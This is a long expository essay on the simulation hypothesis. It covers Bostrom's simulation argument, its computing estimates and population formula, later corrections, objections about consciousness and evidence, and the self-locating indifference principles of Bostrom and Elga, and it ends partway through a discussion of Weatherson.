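# The simulation hypothesis: what it implies about simulators' goals and how it could be tested

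## What the simulation hypothesis says and what would count as evidence

The simulation hypothesis, as the philosopher David Chalmers (2022) defines it in *Reality+*, is the claim that we are and always have been in an artificially designed computer simulation of a world. The word "always" excludes a person who entered a simulation yesterday, and "artificially designed" excludes a program that came into existence at random. For Chalmers, being in a simulation means interacting with it, so that your sensory inputs come from the simulation and your actions affect what happens there.

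This covers people like Neo in the film *The Matrix* (1999), whose biological brain lies in a pod outside the simulation and is connected to it by cables. It also covers people whose brains are part of the program. Chalmers calls the first kind biosims and the second kind pure sims. The debate about probability mostly concerns pure sims, since a working program could produce them in huge numbers, while the supply of brains for pods is limited. Pure sims resemble us only if a computer running the right program can be conscious, which some philosophers deny.

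The simulation argument is distinct from the simulation hypothesis. Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argues that at least one of three claims is true: almost no civilisations at our level survive to technological maturity, almost no mature civilisations run many simulations of people like their ancestors, or almost all people with experiences like ours are simulated. Only the third claim supports the simulation hypothesis. Someone who expects humanity to destroy itself before it can build the necessary computers can accept the argument and still believe that she lives in an ordinary physical world. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, calls the argument basically sound and gives the hypothesis a "substantial probability", but declines to name a number. He reports that people often accept the argument and find it obvious which of the three claims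 is true, but disagree about which one it is. He thinks many of them are overconfident.

The simulation hypothesis predates the simulation argument. Chalmers traces the idea back to Zhuangzi, the Chinese philosopher of around 300 BCE who could not tell whether he was a man who had dreamt of being a butterfly or a butterfly dreaming of being a man. Science fiction added machines to the idea in the 1950s. In James Gunn's "The Naked Sky" (1955), characters who believe they have destroyed a dream machine realise that they can never be sure they have left it. In David Duncan's "The Immortals" (1960), two men enter a computer simulation of the future, barely escape, switch it off, and then wonder whose computer they themselves are part of. Daniel Galouye's novel *Simulacron-3* (1964) described simulated worlds inside simulated worlds, and Rainer Werner Fassbinder filmed it for German television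 in 1973.

Bostrom uses an estimate from *Mind Children*, a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, that a human brain performs the equivalent of about 10^14 operations per second. His annotated bibliography, *The Simulation Argument*, also lists Moravec's essay "Pigs in Cyberspace" among the earlier works on simulation technology. In 2003, Bostrom added the question of what fraction of all observers like us are simulated, and how confident each of us should be, given that fraction, of being one of them. Most of the later debate has framed the argument this way.

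### The contrast with Descartes' demon

René Descartes asked in 1641 how he could know that an evil demon was not deceiving him about everything outside his own mind. In the modern version, a scientist keeps a brain in a vat and feeds it electrical signals. Neither story gives a reason to believe it. The sceptic argues only that we cannot rule it out, and then asks what justifies our belief in tables and chairs.

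Unlike Descartes, Bostrom grants that the world is roughly as we take it to be and that our physics is reliable, and he uses that physics to estimate what a mature civilisation's computers could do. His argument therefore has premises that could be shown empirically to be false. If powerful enough computers were physically impossible, his argument would fail, but Descartes' demon argument would be unaffected. Bostrom's argument also depends on the proportion of minds that are simulated, which he explains by comparison with brains in vats. If a few such brains exist somewhere in an infinite universe, nobody can be perfectly certain of not being one, but nobody has grounds for serious doubt as long as brains in skulls vastly outnumber them. The simulation argument is interesting because simulated minds might outnumber unsimulated ones.

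Jonathan Birch (2012), in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, objects that Bostrom's argument is selectively sceptical, because it relies on good evidence about the physical limits of computation while leaving open whether we are simulated. If we are, the physics we have measured belongs to the simulation and may give us no information about the computers outside it. Bostrom answers this kind of objection by saying that if we are not in a simulation, our physics is genuine and the argument goes through, and if we are in one, the outside world evidently permits simulations and the third claim is true. But Bostrom has worded the third claim in two ways, as saying that *we* are simulated and that *almost all* people like us are simulated. His reply works for the first wording but not the second, because the existence of the one simulation we are in would not show that almost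 all people like us are simulated.

The two kinds of scenario also differ in how much a person in them would be wrong about. The demon's victim is wrong about nearly everything, but Chalmers holds that a person in a perfect simulation of a whole universe is not, because her table, for example, exists and is made of bits. Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, sees less of a difference. He does not take seriously the possibility that we are simulated, but he thinks anyone who does must suspect that "many or all of your memory traces might be cooked up". Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, replies that this does not hold for the usual forms of the hypothesis, and that many everyday beliefs would survive even in a simulation of only part of the world.

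An experiment counts as evidence only for someone who trusts her memory of having done it. If the simulation hypothesis destroyed that trust, no observation could support it, and the reasoning that led to it would be undermined too. The proposed tests therefore all assume simulations in which memories and instruments are mostly reliable.

### Simulators and the kinds of simulation

A *simulator* is the person, civilisation or machine that built or runs a simulation. Chalmers imagines someone in the 23rd century who simulates the early 21st century with a few parameters changed, to see how history would have gone if an election had turned out differently. *Base reality* is the level of reality that is not itself simulated. In this example, the simulator and her computer are in base reality if nobody is simulating the 23rd century.

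Bostrom uses *ancestor-simulation* to mean a simulation of the entire mental history of a civilisation like the simulators' own forebears, detailed enough for its people to be conscious. For example, our descendants might rerun the lives of all the humans who lived before them, which Bostrom puts at roughly 100 billion people. The simulators could leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and store distant stars in compressed form, since they would only need to keep the inhabitants from noticing anything odd. They would belong to what Bostrom calls a *posthuman civilisation*, one that has acquired most of the technology that physical law permits.

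In a *selective simulation*, only one person or a few people are conscious, and the simulators simulate everyone else in less detail. For example, a woman might have colleagues who behave convincingly but experience nothing. Bostrom notes that most simulated people would live in single-person simulations only if these were about 100 billion times as common as ancestor-simulations.

Chalmers also doubts whether small simulations can stay small. If the woman remembers a long video call, something had to generate the other half of the conversation. A convincing caller needs memories and friends of his own, and his friends need the same, so the simulation grows towards the size of the Earth. Chalmers is tentative about this, and still gives at least a one-in-ten chance that, if we are simulated, the simulation is too small to contain much of what we care about.

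A *nested simulation* is one run by people who are themselves simulated. If the 23rd-century historian's world is running on somebody else's computer, her rerun of the 21st century is a nested simulation. Programmers already do something similar when one computer simulates a second, which can simulate a third. The hardware in base reality has to do the computing for every level, and Bostrom suggests that this demand may lead simulators to end a simulation whose inhabitants are about to start building their own.

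### Credence and evidence

Whether we are simulated is a separate question from who would be simulating us and why, and a person can have firm views on either without the other. For example, someone can doubt that there is a burglar downstairs and still know quite well what a burglar would take. A third question is what any observation could show about either matter, and answering it requires a little probability.

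A *credence* is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Bayes' rule tells an agent how to revise a credence after an observation. Write S for "we are simulated", N for "we are not", and E for the observation. Then

P(S | E) = P(E | S) × P(S) / [P(E | S) × P(S) + P(E | N) × P(N)]

where P(S | E) is the credence in S after observing E, and P(E | S) is the probability of the observation if S is true. The rule is easier to use with odds: the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, P(E | S) / P(E | N), which measures how much more probable the observation is if we are simulated than if we are not.

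Suppose your credence in being simulated is 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4 (all figures here are invented). Astronomers then find an unexpected regularity in the sky. You judge that such a finding had a probability of 0.3 if we are simulated and 0.1 if we are not. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds rise to 3 to 4 and your credence rises to 3/7, or about 0.43. Someone who started at 0.01 and assigned the same two probabilities to the finding would end up at about 0.03.

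The starting credence therefore matters a great deal, and much of the disagreement between Chalmers and Godfrey-Smith is about it. Godfrey-Smith doubts that conscious humanlike simulations are possible and that anyone would have a motive to make many of them. Chalmers replies that if we give only 10% credence to their being possible and 10% to their being built in large numbers, and treat the two as independent, we should still have a 1% credence that most humanlike beings are simulated. He thinks 1% is enough to take the hypothesis seriously. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise that credence only to about 3%.

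Now suppose the regularity in the sky has the same probability, say 0.3, on both hypotheses. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 4 and the credence at 0.2. Even if the finding is astonishing, it has no bearing on whether we are simulated. Reports of "glitches in the Matrix" probably have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Bostrom points out that hallucination, bad memory and fraud would produce such reports even in base reality, and that simulators able to create conscious people could presumably also stop them from noticing anomalies.

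An observation E is irrelevant to whether we are simulated only if P(E | S) equals P(E | N). Chalmers argues that we can never prove we are not simulated, because any evidence of ordinary reality could itself be simulated. This seems right about proof, but the fact that E could be simulated shows only that P(E | S) is above zero. For ancestor-simulations, there is some reason to expect the two probabilities to be nearly equal, since a faithful rerun of history would contain about the same things as the original. That reason doesn't apply if the simulators want something else.

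P(E | S) is an average over the goals that simulators might have, weighted by how probable each goal is. Bostrom's example of a decisive observation is a window that pops up in front of you, announces that you are living in a computer simulation and offers more information. No such window has appeared. Suppose that half of all simulators would have shown us one by now and the other half never would. Then the absence of a window has a probability of 0.5 if we are simulated and practically 1 if we are not, so a credence of 0.2 that we are simulated falls to about 0.11. Nobody has good grounds for choosing one half, but treating the absence of a window as neutral evidence also requires an assumption about simulators' goals, namely that all of them would keep quiet.

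An observation can also be evidence about who is simulating us, if anyone is, without changing the probability that we are simulated. Suppose that simulators are equally likely to be historians or entertainers, and that we observe that our century is dull. Let this observation have a probability of 0.9 if historians run our world, 0.1 if entertainers do, and 0.5 in base reality. The average over the two kinds of simulator is 0.5, the same as in base reality, so our credence in being simulated does not change. But given that we are simulated, the odds that the simulators are historians rather than entertainers rise from even to 9 to 1.

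Some evidence bears on the hypothesis even though it isn't a sign of a simulation. Bostrom observes that at least one of his three claims must be true, so evidence against one makes the others more probable. In 2003 he suggested dividing one's credence roughly evenly among the three. Suppose that humanity comes close to technological maturity with no great danger in sight, and that this is half as probable under the first claim, that civilisations like ours nearly always perish, as under either of the others. Credence in the first claim then falls from a third to 0.2, and credence in each of the others rises to 0.4, including the claim that almost all people like us are simulated.

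## The simulation argument, premise by premise

Bostrom's argument assumes *substrate-independence*, the claim that a mind does not need carbon-based neurons and that a silicon processor carrying out the right computations could also have experiences. Bostrom takes this claim as given, but he needs only a weak form of it. It is enough that a computer running a suitable program would in fact be conscious, even if this is not a necessary truth. He assumes that a program would be conscious if it copied the computational processes of a human brain in fine enough detail, for example synapse by synapse, but not that everything that behaves like a human is conscious.

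Neurotransmitters and other chemicals smaller than a synapse affect how people think and learn. This is consistent with the weak claim, under which they affect experience only by affecting the brain's computations. Suppose that any two brains whose synapses discharge at the same times have the same experiences. A simulation that reproduced the discharges would then reproduce the experience, and the programmers could leave out any chemical detail that didn't affect the discharges.

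### The computing estimates

The next premise is that a posthuman civilisation could afford to run a great many ancestor-simulations. Moravec's figure of 10^14 operations per second for a human brain comes from the retina. Researchers already understood how retinal tissue enhances contrast and had replicated it on a computer, so the cost of doing so gave a basis for estimating the cost of the whole brain. A different method, which counts synapses and how often they fire, gives 10^16 to 10^17. Bostrom then multiplies:

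100 billion people × 50 years each × 30 million seconds per year × 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second

Bostrom estimates that simulating the whole mental history of humankind would take 10^33 to 10^36 operations. Multiplying his figures gives about 10^34 to 10^37, ten times as much. The slip is harmless because he allows for an error of several orders of magnitude.

For the available computing power, he uses Robert Bradbury's rough estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10^42 operations per second. The estimate assumes only mechanisms that engineers already understand. Even on the corrected figures, such a computer could simulate all of human mental history in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. The physicist Seth Lloyd's theoretical upper limit for a one-kilogram computer is far higher, at 5 × 10^50 operations per second.

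These figures cover brains only. Bostrom thinks simulating the rest of the world would add little computation, provided that the simulators include only what people could notice. Sensory input amounts to no more than about 10^8 bits per second for each person. The program could generate what someone sees through an electron microscope at the moment she looks. Computers are harder to fake, because we design them so that microscopic events produce results we can check, and the simulators might have to simulate ours down to individual logic elements. If something went wrong, they could edit the memories of whoever noticed, or go back a few seconds and run the scene again. The argument doesn't require simulating a whole universe in full detail, which would take vastly more computing power.

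### The formula and the three claims

To find the share of people who are simulated, Bostrom defines three quantities:

- f_P is the fraction of civilisations at our level that reach a posthuman stage.
- N is the average number of ancestor-simulations that a posthuman civilisation runs.
- H is the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it becomes posthuman.

Each ancestor-simulation reruns a whole history and so contains H people. For every civilisation at our level there are then, on average, H unsimulated people and f_P × N × H simulated ones. The share of people who are simulated is

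f_sim = f_P N H / (f_P N H + H)

Some posthuman civilisations may have no interest in ancestor-simulations. Let f_I be the fraction that are interested, or that contain at least some individuals with the interest and the resources, and let N_I be the average number of simulations that these civilisations run. Then N = f_I N_I, and H cancels:

f_sim = f_P f_I N_I / (f_P f_I N_I + 1)

The product f_P f_I N_I is the number of simulated histories for each unsimulated one.

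Suppose that one civilisation in a hundred becomes posthuman, that one in a hundred of those is interested in running simulations, and that each interested civilisation runs a million. A million is modest, since the planet-sized computer could run that many in about fifteen seconds, even at the highest estimate of the brain's computing power. The product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100, so f_sim is 100/101, or about 0.99. If only one posthuman civilisation in a billion is interested and the other figures stay the same, the product falls to 0.00001, and f_sim is also about 0.00001.

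Between these two cases, f_sim passes one half when one posthuman civilisation in ten thousand is interested. If each interested civilisation ran a trillion simulations instead of a million, f_sim would pass one half at one in ten billion. Bostrom thinks N_I is extremely large, so he concludes that f_P is close to zero, or f_I is close to zero, or f_sim is close to one. This conclusion depends on the size of N_I. If f_P and f_I were both one in a thousand and N_I were only a million, exactly half of all people would be simulated, and someone might reasonably say that none of the three claims was true.

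The first claim, that f_P is close to zero, is true only if nearly every civilisation at our level fails to reach technological maturity. Bostrom mostly has extinction in mind, but permanent stagnation would lower f_P just as much. Humanity's extinction alone would not make the claim true, because almost all other civilisations at our level would also have to fail, including those that are more careful than we are or face different dangers.

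For f_I to be close to zero, either almost all mature civilisations must ban ancestor-simulations and be able to enforce the ban on everybody, or almost all of their individual members must lose the wish to run any. Bostrom points out that many humans would run them now if they could afford to. He infers that if f_I is close to zero, posthuman societies contain no fairly wealthy individuals who have the full range of human desires and are free to act on them. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* adds that civilisations may abstain to protect themselves from being shut down. Bostrom replies in his annotated bibliography, *The Simulation Argument*, that this restraint would have to be almost universal, since a few members acting against their civilisation's interest could still produce most of the people like us.

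The third claim, that f_sim is close to one, can be true even if most civilisations never mature or take no interest in their ancestors, as the first worked case shows. The claim is about the population of the universe, so applying it to yourself requires a further principle, the bland indifference principle. If that principle is right, it is hard to believe both that we live in base reality and that our descendants will run many ancestor-simulations.

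### Whether simulated people would be conscious

Beisbart (2014), in *Are We Sims?*, grants substrate-independence but questions whether a computer that simulates a brain would have the right structure. Such a computer could print a line of numbers for each simulated moment. Each machine state could then be paired with the brain state its line describes, and the machine's states would occur in the same order as the brain's. Beisbart accepts that this correspondence is genuine, but it holds between whole states, and the machine's parts do not interact as neurons do. A neuron acts on the neurons it is connected to, whereas an ordinary computer fetches numbers from memory, calculates with them and stores the results.

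Beisbart also observes that computers simulate all kinds of systems. When a computer simulates a galaxy, its states can be paired with the galaxy's in the same way, and he thinks it unreasonable to infer that a machine is conscious merely because its numbers represent a brain instead. Whether a machine is simulating a brain may also depend partly on how its users read the output, and if so, simulating a brain seems a poor basis for consciousness.

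One possible reply is that the numbers do more than describe the brain, because the number stored for one neuron helps determine the number stored for the next. The brain's pattern of influence therefore exists in the computer too, although every influence passes through a processor. Philosophers of mind disagree about whether such a pattern is enough for consciousness or whether the physical parts must be connected like neurons, and Bostrom's paper doesn't argue for an answer.

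Beisbart's objection also leaves out purpose-built machines whose electronic parts are connected like neurons, partly because existing brain simulations run on general-purpose computers and special hardware is harder to build. These seem weak reasons to rule out such machines for a civilisation that could turn a planet into a computer. Still, if only special hardware can be conscious, we can no longer use the figure of 10^42 operations per second to estimate how many conscious people such a civilisation could produce, and N_I becomes much more uncertain.

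In *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments*, Summers and Arvan (2021) challenge substrate-independence. They cite recent findings that the size of a nerve impulse can matter as well as its presence, and that neurons influence one another through continuously varying electromagnetic fields. This evidence suggests that the brain is more like an analogue computer, which works by changing physical magnitudes, than a digital one, which manipulates ones and zeros. For example, a mercury thermometer works because its mercury physically expands, while a digital computer can calculate that expansion without any part of it expanding.

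The difference might not matter if experience depended only on the results of the calculation, since a digital computer can approximate a continuous quantity very closely. Summers and Arvan therefore add two theories of consciousness under which the difference could matter. According to *panpsychism*, consciousness or something like it is a fundamental property of matter, as mass and charge are. According to *panqualityism*, qualities such as redness pervade the physical world and conscious beings experience them. If either theory is true, a program that only calculates what a brain would do may produce no experience, or only an incoherent jumble. Summers and Arvan do not claim that either theory is true, only that both are serious enough to make it unreasonable to assume substrate-independence without argument.

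A civilisation could try to build analogue simulations instead. Summers and Arvan doubt this would help, because existing analogue computers control only a few quantities, such as voltage and frequency, and a machine that reproduced everything relevant might be another brain. That would leave only people like Neo, who have biological brains connected to a simulated world. Summers and Arvan expect such people to be rare, partly because few would choose an ordinary simulated life over a more exciting one.

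If substrate-independence is false, ancestor-simulations contain almost no conscious people, and f_sim can be close to zero even if many civilisations mature and run huge numbers of them. This is a fourth possibility beside Bostrom's three, and giving it some credence leaves less for the others. If you give substrate-independence a credence of one half, and divide your credence evenly among the three claims on the assumption that it is true, your credence that almost all people like us are simulated is one sixth instead of one third. Objections to substrate-independence therefore lower the probability of the simulation hypothesis, but they would make it negligible only for someone nearly certain that digital minds are impossible.

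### The population error

*A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (Bostrom and Kulczycki, 2011) reports a mathematical mistake in the original paper. The formula uses the same average population, H, for all civilisations, but only posthuman civilisations can run simulations, and they may have had unusually small populations before becoming posthuman.

Suppose one civilisation has 10 trillion people and dies out, while another becomes posthuman after 100 billion people have lived in it and runs ten simulations of its history. With f_P = 0.5 and N = 10, the formula gives f_sim = 5/6, or about 0.83. But there are 1 trillion simulated people and 10.1 trillion unsimulated ones, so the true share is about 0.09. With more extreme figures, all three of Bostrom's claims could be false at once.

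Multiplying f_P f_I N_I by the average population of the civilisations that run simulations, divided by the average population of all civilisations, corrects the formula. This assumes that the number of simulations a civilisation runs does not depend on its population. In the example, the ratio is about 0.02, which reduces the product from 5 to 0.1. If N_I is enormous, f_sim can stay low only if the civilisations that run simulations have a vastly smaller average population than civilisations as a whole.

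The first repair, suggested by Bostrom and Kulczycki, is to assume that civilisations that do not run many simulations have, on average, at most a million times as many people before the posthuman stage as those that do. Suppose the simulating civilisations have about 100 billion each, roughly the number of humans born so far. The assumption would then be false only if the others averaged more than 100 million billion. A steady population of 20 billion would take some 100 million years to reach that total, and a species like ours would probably die out or reach the posthuman stage long before then.

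The assumption is plausible, but the proof in the paper's appendix relies on a stronger one, as Wehr (2017) found in *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*. The proof sets the thresholds at 1% for the first two claims and 99% for the third. Wehr shows that with those thresholds and a population ratio of up to a million, the conclusion follows only if a "significant number" of simulations means about a trillion. This makes the second claim much easier to believe, because it would be true if almost every posthuman civilisation ran fewer than a trillion ancestor-simulations, even if many of them ran a billion.

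By these estimates, a posthuman civilisation could run a trillion ancestor-simulations, since the planet-sized computer would need only about six months even at the highest estimate for the brain. But this capacity is a poor guide to whether the civilisation would want to run that many, even if it wanted to run some. Bostrom's second claim seemed surprising largely because it suggested that almost nobody in a mature civilisation would ever run ancestor-simulations.

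The number of simulations needed falls sharply if the third claim says only that simulated people outnumber unsimulated ones. Wehr also works out this version, assuming no difference in population. In it, at least 99% of civilisations fail to mature, or at least half of the mature ones run fewer than 200 simulations, or you are more likely simulated than not. Wehr suspects that the second is true, because of the expense of the simulations and the suffering in them.

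Bostrom and Kulczycki's second repair uses what we know about our own place in history, simulated or not, instead of counting whole populations. They rank people by how close their births were to the creation of the first one-megahertz processor. At most one person in any history can have rank one billion, however long the history goes on. If you have that rank, you can compare yourself with the others who have it, one for each history that gets that far. A civilisation that lasts 100 million years without maturing therefore adds just one person to the comparison, the same as each simulated history.

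The method assumes that nothing else we know distinguishes us from the people with that rank in simulations. Suppose we learned that every simulating civilisation ran its simulations within a year of building its first megahertz processor, and ended any simulation whose people fell more than a few years behind that schedule. We built our first such processor decades ago, so this would be evidence that we are not simulated. Bostrom and Kulczycki know of no evidence of this kind, but Wehr thinks they have overlooked some. We know that we live on a single planet with enough nuclear weapons to destroy our civilisation. If civilisations in that situation rarely mature, few simulated histories will include it, because ancestor-simulations copy the histories of civilisations that survived.

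Wehr is right that this knowledge belongs in the calculation. But if each surviving civilisation produces a million simulated histories, cutting the number of survivors among civilisations like ours by a factor of ten or a hundred still leaves most people in our position simulated. The conclusion reverses only if almost all civilisations like ours perish, which amounts to Bostrom's first claim applied to civilisations that resemble our own. The second repair therefore seems better, because it does not need the assumption about total populations, although it still needs N_I to be large.

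### Evidence about computers from inside a simulation

Birch objects that all of these estimates rest on physics as we observe it. Bostrom credits a 2004 manuscript by F. Besnard with a version of the same objection. Bostrom replies that either we are simulated or our physics is genuine, but this does not show that simulations are common. Birch supposes that our simulators might need a computer the size of a galaxy to simulate a single person. Many civilisations could then mature and want to run ancestor-simulations but be unable to run many, and all three claims about civilisations would be false.

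Birch argues that the computers we see don't set a minimum for the power of the simulators' computers. Even if a real computer must be at least as powerful as any computer it simulates, the simulators need not simulate a powerful one. According to Birch, they need only give someone the experience of seeing one, or of reading convincing physics papers about what a planet-sized one could do, and that takes no more computing power than simulating the person.

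The reply by cases therefore supports only a weaker conclusion, that either we are simulated or one of the three claims about civilisations is true. Even that assumes that if we are not simulated, nothing else, such as Descartes' demon, is deceiving us about physics. Birch thinks the weaker conclusion no longer forces anyone to take the simulation hypothesis seriously. This seems wrong, at least if we accept the bland indifference principle.

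If you have a credence of 0.7 that at least one of the first two claims is true, the other 0.3 covers the possibilities in which both are false. In all of these, either we are simulated or the third claim is true. If the third claim means that at least 99% of people like us are simulated, then by the indifference principle your credence that it is true and you are unsimulated can be at most 0.01. Your credence that you are simulated must therefore be at least 0.29. Some of that may go to worlds like the one with the galaxy-sized computer, where simulations are rare and we happen to be in one.

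Birch disagrees on the basis of an analogy. Suppose you are told that 60% of people carry a stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effects. If you know nothing else, your credence that you carry it should be 0.6. Now suppose only non-carriers are reliably told the true figure. If you are a carrier, the figure you heard may be wrong, so Birch sees no reason why your credence should still be at least 0.6.

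The answer depends on how often carriers hear the figure of 60%. Suppose that before hearing any figure, you thought the true share was equally likely to be 60% or 10%. If carriers always hear "60%", whatever the truth, then after hearing it your credence that you are a carrier should be 0.35/0.55, or about 0.64. If carriers hear "60%" only one time in ten, your credence should be 0.035/0.235, or about 0.15. In the second case, hearing the figure is evidence that you are not a carrier, because non-carriers hear it much more often.

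In the simulation argument, observing physics that would allow enormous computers corresponds to hearing "60%". The credence of at least 0.29 holds only if 99% of the people who observe such physics are simulated. This condition is not hard to meet in ancestor-simulations, because the simulators are copying a world whose physics did allow enormous computers. Birch stresses that simulators might mislead the people they create about the laws of nature, but this would undermine the reply only if they hid the possibility of powerful computers from nearly all of those people. Birch's own example is civilisations that delight in creating people whose apparent physics is more permissive than the real physics. That would make our observations more likely if we are simulated, which would strengthen the case that we are.

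The reply by cases is therefore a better defence of the conclusion about us than of the conclusion about civilisations in general. Someone persuaded by it that she is simulated can infer that at least one simulation exists and that the outside world permits it. But she would need some idea of her simulators' goals to infer that they run many other simulations, or that their world resembles the one she sees.

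## From the share of simulated observers to one's own probability

You can know everything about what a world contains and still not know which of its inhabitants you are. For example, you could know that 99 of every 100 people like you are simulated and still be unsure whether you are one of the 99. Philosophers call this *self-locating uncertainty*. A hiker is in a similar position if she has a perfect map but doesn't know where she is on it.

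To get from the census to an answer, Bostrom uses the *bland indifference principle*. Let SIM be the claim that you are simulated, and Cr your credence. Then

Cr(SIM | f_sim = x) = x

where f_sim is again the simulated share of all observers with human-type experiences. The principle applies only if you have no information indicating that your own experiences are more or less likely than other human-type experiences to belong to a simulated person.

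The principle doesn't determine f_sim. If your credence is 0.3 that the share is 0.99 and 0.7 that it is zero, your credence in being simulated should be 0.3 × 0.99, or about 0.3. Unlike this principle, older indifference principles required you to divide your credence evenly whenever you lacked evidence, which leads to contradictions. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 metres, and you know nothing else about them. If you spread your credence evenly over the possible lengths, the probability that the next cube has sides shorter than 1 metre is one half. If you spread it evenly over the possible volumes, it is one eighth. Bostrom's principle concerns only which observer you are, and he holds that this restriction protects it from such paradoxes.

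### What Bostrom's supports prove

Birch's example of the stretch of DNA with no noticeable effects adapts one that Bostrom uses to defend the principle. Carriers and non-carriers have different experiences, as any two people do, but you can't tell from yours whether you are a carrier. Until a laboratory sequences your DNA, your credence that you are one should therefore equal the share of people who are carriers.

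This shows that a share can determine your credence even if the people counted differ from you. But what we know about how people inherit DNA gives us reason to think that a sequence without effects is unrelated to traits such as a love of gardening. We know nothing comparable about how simulators choose which lives to create.

Bostrom also imagines everyone betting on whether they are simulated. If almost everyone is simulated and they all bet that they are, almost everyone wins. A version with prices supports setting one's probability equal to the exact share of observers who are simulated. Suppose that 100 people, 99 of them simulated, each buy a ticket that pays £1 if its owner is simulated. As a group, they make money if each ticket costs less than 99 pence and lose money if it costs more.

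The bets show which policy is best for a group whose members must all bet the same way. Most people were not born in Iceland, so if everybody bet that they weren't, nearly everybody would win. But someone who knows from her birth certificate that she was born there should bet that she was. The argument is therefore most persuasive for people with exactly the same experiences, since none of them can notice anything that would justify a different bet. Even then, someone who cares only about her own winnings may ask why the group's break-even price should be hers.

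Bostrom's remaining argument for setting your credence equal to the simulated share uses a series of cases in which that share rises from 98% to 99%, 99.9%, 99.9999% and so on. If everyone were simulated, you could deduce that you were, so it seems plausible that your credence should approach certainty as the share approaches 100%. But many other rules have this property. If your credence were the square of the share, it would also approach 1, but a share of one half would give you a credence of only a quarter. The series makes it odd to stay confident that you're unsimulated until the share reaches 100% and then jump to certainty that you're simulated, but it doesn't show that your credence must equal the share.

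### Indifference between duplicates

The principle is easiest to defend when the other observers have exactly your experiences and apparent memories. Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004) argues for it in this case. Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable battlestation on the moon when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never sends false or misleading messages. The Force has created a duplicate of him, Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. Dup's experiences are indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's, including reading the same message. If Dup doesn't surrender within ten minutes, the Force will torture him.

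Dr. Evil can't use his memories of growing up as Dr. Evil to conclude that the threat concerns somebody else, because Dup has the same apparent memories and could reason in the same way. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should have a credence of one half that he is Dup, and should surrender.

Elga states his principle in terms of *centred worlds*. A centred world is a complete description of a possible world together with a particular person and time in it, like the map with the hiker's position marked. Two centred worlds are *similar* if they belong to the same possible world and the people at their centres cannot tell their situations apart. Under the principle, similar centred worlds deserve equal credence. If 99 simulated people and one unsimulated person are all in your present subjective state, you should give a credence of 0.01 to being each of them, and so 0.99 to being simulated.

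To argue for equality rather than mere doubt, Elga adds a coin toss. While a man named Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. Whatever the result, they make a duplicate of him, and both wake up in indistinguishable states. Al knew the plan beforehand. Elga makes three claims about the credences Al should have on waking:

- His credence in heads should be 0.1.
- Given that he is Al, his credence in heads should be 0.1, because the toss makes no difference to the duplication.
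- Given that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, his credence in heads should again be 0.1.

The second claim makes "tails and Al" nine times as probable as "heads and Al", and the third does the same for "tails and duplicate". The two tails possibilities are therefore equally probable, at 0.45 each. "Heads and Al" gets 0.05, which leaves 0.05 for "heads and duplicate". So Al should have a credence of 0.5 that he is Al.

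The third claim is the controversial one, and Elga defends it with a variant in which only one of the two wakes up. If the coin lands heads, the researchers wake Al and put the duplicate into a coma, and if it lands tails, they do the reverse. Whoever wakes up knows that he is Al if the coin landed heads and the duplicate if it landed tails. Elga says that this person has learned nothing relevant to the toss, so his credence in heads should still be 0.1.

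Critics object that this step is circular. Let a be Al's credence that he is Al before he learns how the toss determined who woke up. By Bayes' rule, his credence in heads after learning it should be 0.1a / [0.1a + 0.9(1 − a)]. This equals 0.1 only if a is one half, which is what Elga wants to prove. If a were 0.9, the new credence would be 0.5.

The critics seem right that someone who rejects indifference doesn't have to accept the step. But the coma case shows a problem with rejecting indifference. Elga points out that if Al should trust his memories on waking, he can predict the night before that whoever wakes up will be justified in feeling confident that the coin landed heads. Yet he knows that it has a 90% chance of landing tails. It is hard to believe that a fair-minded person should plan to end up with that opinion whatever happens.

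Elga's principle compares only people who exist in the same possible world, so it doesn't make every sceptical story probable. He calls it absurd to give equal credence to the ordinary world and to a different possible world in which you are a brain in a vat. He borrows a story from the philosopher Hartry Field about a maintenance man who is dusting some brains in vats and notices that the program feeding them experiences is labelled as showing a maintenance man dusting brains in vats. If many of the brains are in the same subjective state as the man, he should be confident that he is one of them. He can keep his beliefs about what the world contains, but he has to give up his belief about where he is in it.

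Elga admits some discomfort with the result. Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance by installing hundreds of brains in vats with his own experiences, each of which would be tortured if it *did* surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of brains that would be tortured if they did not surrender, and Dr. Evil with millions more of his own. Whether Dr. Evil ought to surrender would then depend on who had won this "brain race".

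### Observers who are merely alike

Elga's argument supports only part of what Bostrom needs, because it covers only duplicates of you. Most people in ancestor-simulations would have different childhoods, jobs and thoughts from yours. Bostrom maintains that the principle still holds, provided that nothing you know bears on which of these people are simulated.

Bayes' rule shows what this proviso amounts to. Let E be your total evidence, including everything you have experienced. If a share x of people are simulated, the odds that you are simulated, given E, are

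[x / (1 − x)] × [P(E | simulated) / P(E | unsimulated)]

With x = 0.99, the first factor is 99. Your credence equals the share only if the second factor, the likelihood ratio, is 1. For duplicates, the ratio is automatically 1 if evidence consists of experience and everyone in each group has your experiences. For people who are merely of the same kind, a ratio of 1 needs justification.

Brian Weatherson (2003), in *Are You a Sim?*, argues that Bostrom has given none. He treats Bostrom's principle as an instance of a general rule that your credence in having any property should equal the share of people who have it. He tests four readings of that rule on an imaginary rational person called Rat.

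The rule is false if it covers all properties and Rat's present credences, because Rat may know that few people like spaghetti westerns and also know that she does. Bostrom would agree, so Weatherson next restricts the rule to properties Rat doesn't know whether she has. He invents a property to show that this version is also false. Last night Rat stubbed her toe while listening to bootleg recordings, watching baseball and thinking about the simulation argument. She is practically certain that nobody else has had an experience quite like this. C-people are people who have had such an experience. A "suman" is either an unsimulated C-person or a simulated person who is not a C-person.

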